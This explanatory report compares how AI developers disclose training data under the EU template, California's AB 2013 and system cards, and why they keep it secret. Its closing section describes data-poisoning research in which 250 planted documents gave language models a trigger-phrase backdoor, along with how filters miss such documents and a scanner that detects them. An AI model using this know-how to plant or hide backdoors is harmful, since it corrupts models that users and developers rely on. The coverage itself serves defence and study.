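Some of these answers are informative. Anthropic's use of physical texts, for example, is consistent with buying and scanning books, the method that the *Bartz* ruling left open to developers. Other answers reveal very little. "More than 10 trillion tokens" is the highest range in the template, and almost any large new model would fall into it. OpenAI's stated crawling period begins more than two years before the company existed, so its data presumably includes pages that someone else collected. Neither company names any website it crawled, which is hard to reconcile with the template, though the AI Office is responsible for deciding whether this breaks the law.

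Even complete answers to the template would leave most of a developer's choices unknown. On data processing, developers must explain only how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. Anthropic describes its measures against illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". OpenAI mentions keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. Developers don't have to disclose what kinds of data their quality classifiers score highly or how often the model trained on each source.

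Blankvoort and colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grade the summaries. Their *Methodology* (2026) defines a summary as transparent if it is clear, accurate and consistent, and as useful if people can act on it. The table shows some of the grades from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which run from A+ to F.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
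|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The best grades went mostly to small developers and public projects. Phi-4 is an open-weight model and has the lowest grades of all, so releasing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee a good summary. The grades reflect one group's method, but anyone can check the most serious complaint, that many summaries are missing. The AI Accountability Lab found 80 summaries, and none for another 46 models that it thinks need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these summaries may exist but be hard to find, so Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Recommendations*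 (2026) include linking to the summary from the model's other web pages and documents. The lab also notes press reports that the AI Office is investigating whether companies comply.

The AI Act has stricter data rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 10 requires their developers to document where the data came from and how they cleaned and labelled it, and to check it for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect, and as free of errors as possible. A developer of a hiring tool would have to check its data for the kind of skew that Gururangan and colleagues found in GPT-3's quality filter. The documentation goes to regulators rather than the public.

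The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026.

### California's training data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law lists twelve items, among them:

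- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how many data points they contain
- whether they include copyrighted works or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it

The item about cleaning comes closer to addressing selection than anything in the European template, but a developer can answer it in a sentence. OpenAI writes in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it uses "a variety of techniques" to process its datasets and improve its models. It also acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted works and personal information.

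OpenAI also says that it began collecting data around 2018 and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021. But it released GPT-3 in 2020, so it may be counting only the systems that the law covers. The 2018 date differs from the starting year in its European summary, perhaps because one document gives the age of the pages and the other gives the date when OpenAI obtained them. Readers can't resolve these differences because neither document links its dates to particular datasets. The law sets no penalty of its own for a vague answer.

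### What system cards disclose about selection

Developers publish a system card or model card with most major models, mainly to report safety tests. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both data and filtering in one sentence. OpenAI writes that it used diverse datasets, "filtered through our data processing pipeline", partly to reduce personal information. The earlier card for GPT-5.6 gave more detail, naming three kinds of source and mentioning "safety classifiers". The European summary now supplies some of that information, but readers have to know that it exists.

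Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names two methods, "deduplication and classification", without specifying what the classifiers detect. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists deduplication, respect for robots.txt, safety filtering and quality filtering.

OpenAI says in *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) that it excludes websites that mainly collect personal information and those known for spam or illegal content. Its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that models may still learn from some personal information, for example to recognise public figures.

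By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues published the corpus for Olmo 3, the code used to filter it, and the number of documents left after each step. The table compares that release with what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose in the data sections of these cards and in the two European summaries.

| Question | OpenAI and Anthropic | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which websites supplied the most text? | Categories only | Anyone can count them in the corpus |
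| What does the quality classifier favour? | Not disclosed | Text resembling DCLM's reference set and chatbot conversations |
| How much did the filters remove? | Not disclosed | Published for each step |
| How often did the model train on each source? | Not disclosed | Published mixture weights |
| Did the developer test the effect of its choices? | Not disclosed | Published experiments on small models |

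The same documents also leave out whether the developers filtered weapons-related text and how precise their filters were. The Astra card's overview attributes the model's better alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data, which could mean adding documents like those in *Alignment Pretraining*, removing some text or changing the weight given to each source. To test the claim, outside researchers would need to know which of these the developer did.

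Full disclosure would not answer every question, because even a developer with all the records can struggle to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Anthropic knows what it trained Claude Sonnet 5 on, but says only that the model's skill at cybersecurity "likely emerges from its general capabilities" rather than from training aimed at that skill.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their data choices secret. A good data recipe like DCLM's can save a lot of compute, and a rival could copy it quickly. xAI made a similar argument in December 2025 when it sued California over Assembly Bill 2013, claiming the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

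This is a reasonable argument for hiding thresholds and mixture weights, but a weaker one for hiding sources. A rival couldn't learn from a list of websites how to score or combine their pages, and most developers start from much the same public web. In its comments on the European template, the advocacy group Open Future (2024) accepts that developers can't share all their data, but argues that trade secrets shouldn't be a "blanket justification" when people have legitimate reasons to know what the data contains. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* notes that the Commission made some allowance for business secrets. This helps explain why developers give ranges and general descriptions in the template.

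Developers also fear lawsuits. After Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, company lawyers would be reluctant to publish a list of sources. For authors, the same risk is a reason to make the list public, since they can't object to a use they can't discover. It is also an argument for making disclosure compulsory. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that publishes a full list attracts lawsuits, while a competitor that used the same sources without disclosing them does not.

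The third reason is that detailed disclosures could be misused. Someone who knows exactly how a quality classifier works can write spam that passes it, and a precise list of the documents a developer removed as dangerous would help people who want such material find it. Developers could avoid most of this by showing the details only to regulators or auditors under confidentiality. They could still publish each filter's purpose, the amount it removed and its measured error rates, which would not help a spammer much.

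### Planted documents

Provenance also matters because some people may put text on the web to change the models that train on it. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more data and the same number of planted documents would be a smaller share of it.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that this was wrong for the case they tested. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, a harmless but unwanted behaviour. Planting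 100 documents did not reliably teach the behaviour, but planting 250 did at every model size.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was about the same. If the effect depended on the share, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need more than 300,000 such documents to match the share in the smallest model's data. If it depends on the number of documents, a few hundred might be enough, although the study did not test a corpus anywhere near that size.

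The experiment also used a very simple behaviour, writing gibberish on cue. The result doesn't show that so few documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as writing insecure code only for certain users, or that the gibberish would survive the long post-training that commercial models receive. In the researchers' own tests, further training on clean text weakened the behaviour.

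The finding means that adding more good text may not dilute the effect of a few bad documents. Even a source that makes up a tiny part of the corpus can be a risk if anyone can post to it, so judging sources by their average quality isn't enough. Filters are less protective than their recall makes them look, because one that catches 95% of 5,000 planted documents still lets 250 through. A quality classifier may miss them all if they are well written. Developers who repeat their most trusted sources several times have particular reason to check who can edit those sources.

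When a dataset consists of links, as LAION-5B does, whoever controls a linked web address can change what it shows after the dataset's creators have checked it. The creators can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of each item, so that developers can discard anything that no longer matches.

Later work on defence has concentrated on finished models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that looks for planted behaviours without knowing in advance what they are or what triggers them. A model that has learned such a behaviour tends to have memorised some of the planted examples and can be made to repeat them, which the scanner exploits. It needs access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on those a company offers only through its own service. If the scanner recovers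 a planted example, a developer with good records can trace the text to its source, remove everything else from that source, and find out which other models were trained on data from it.
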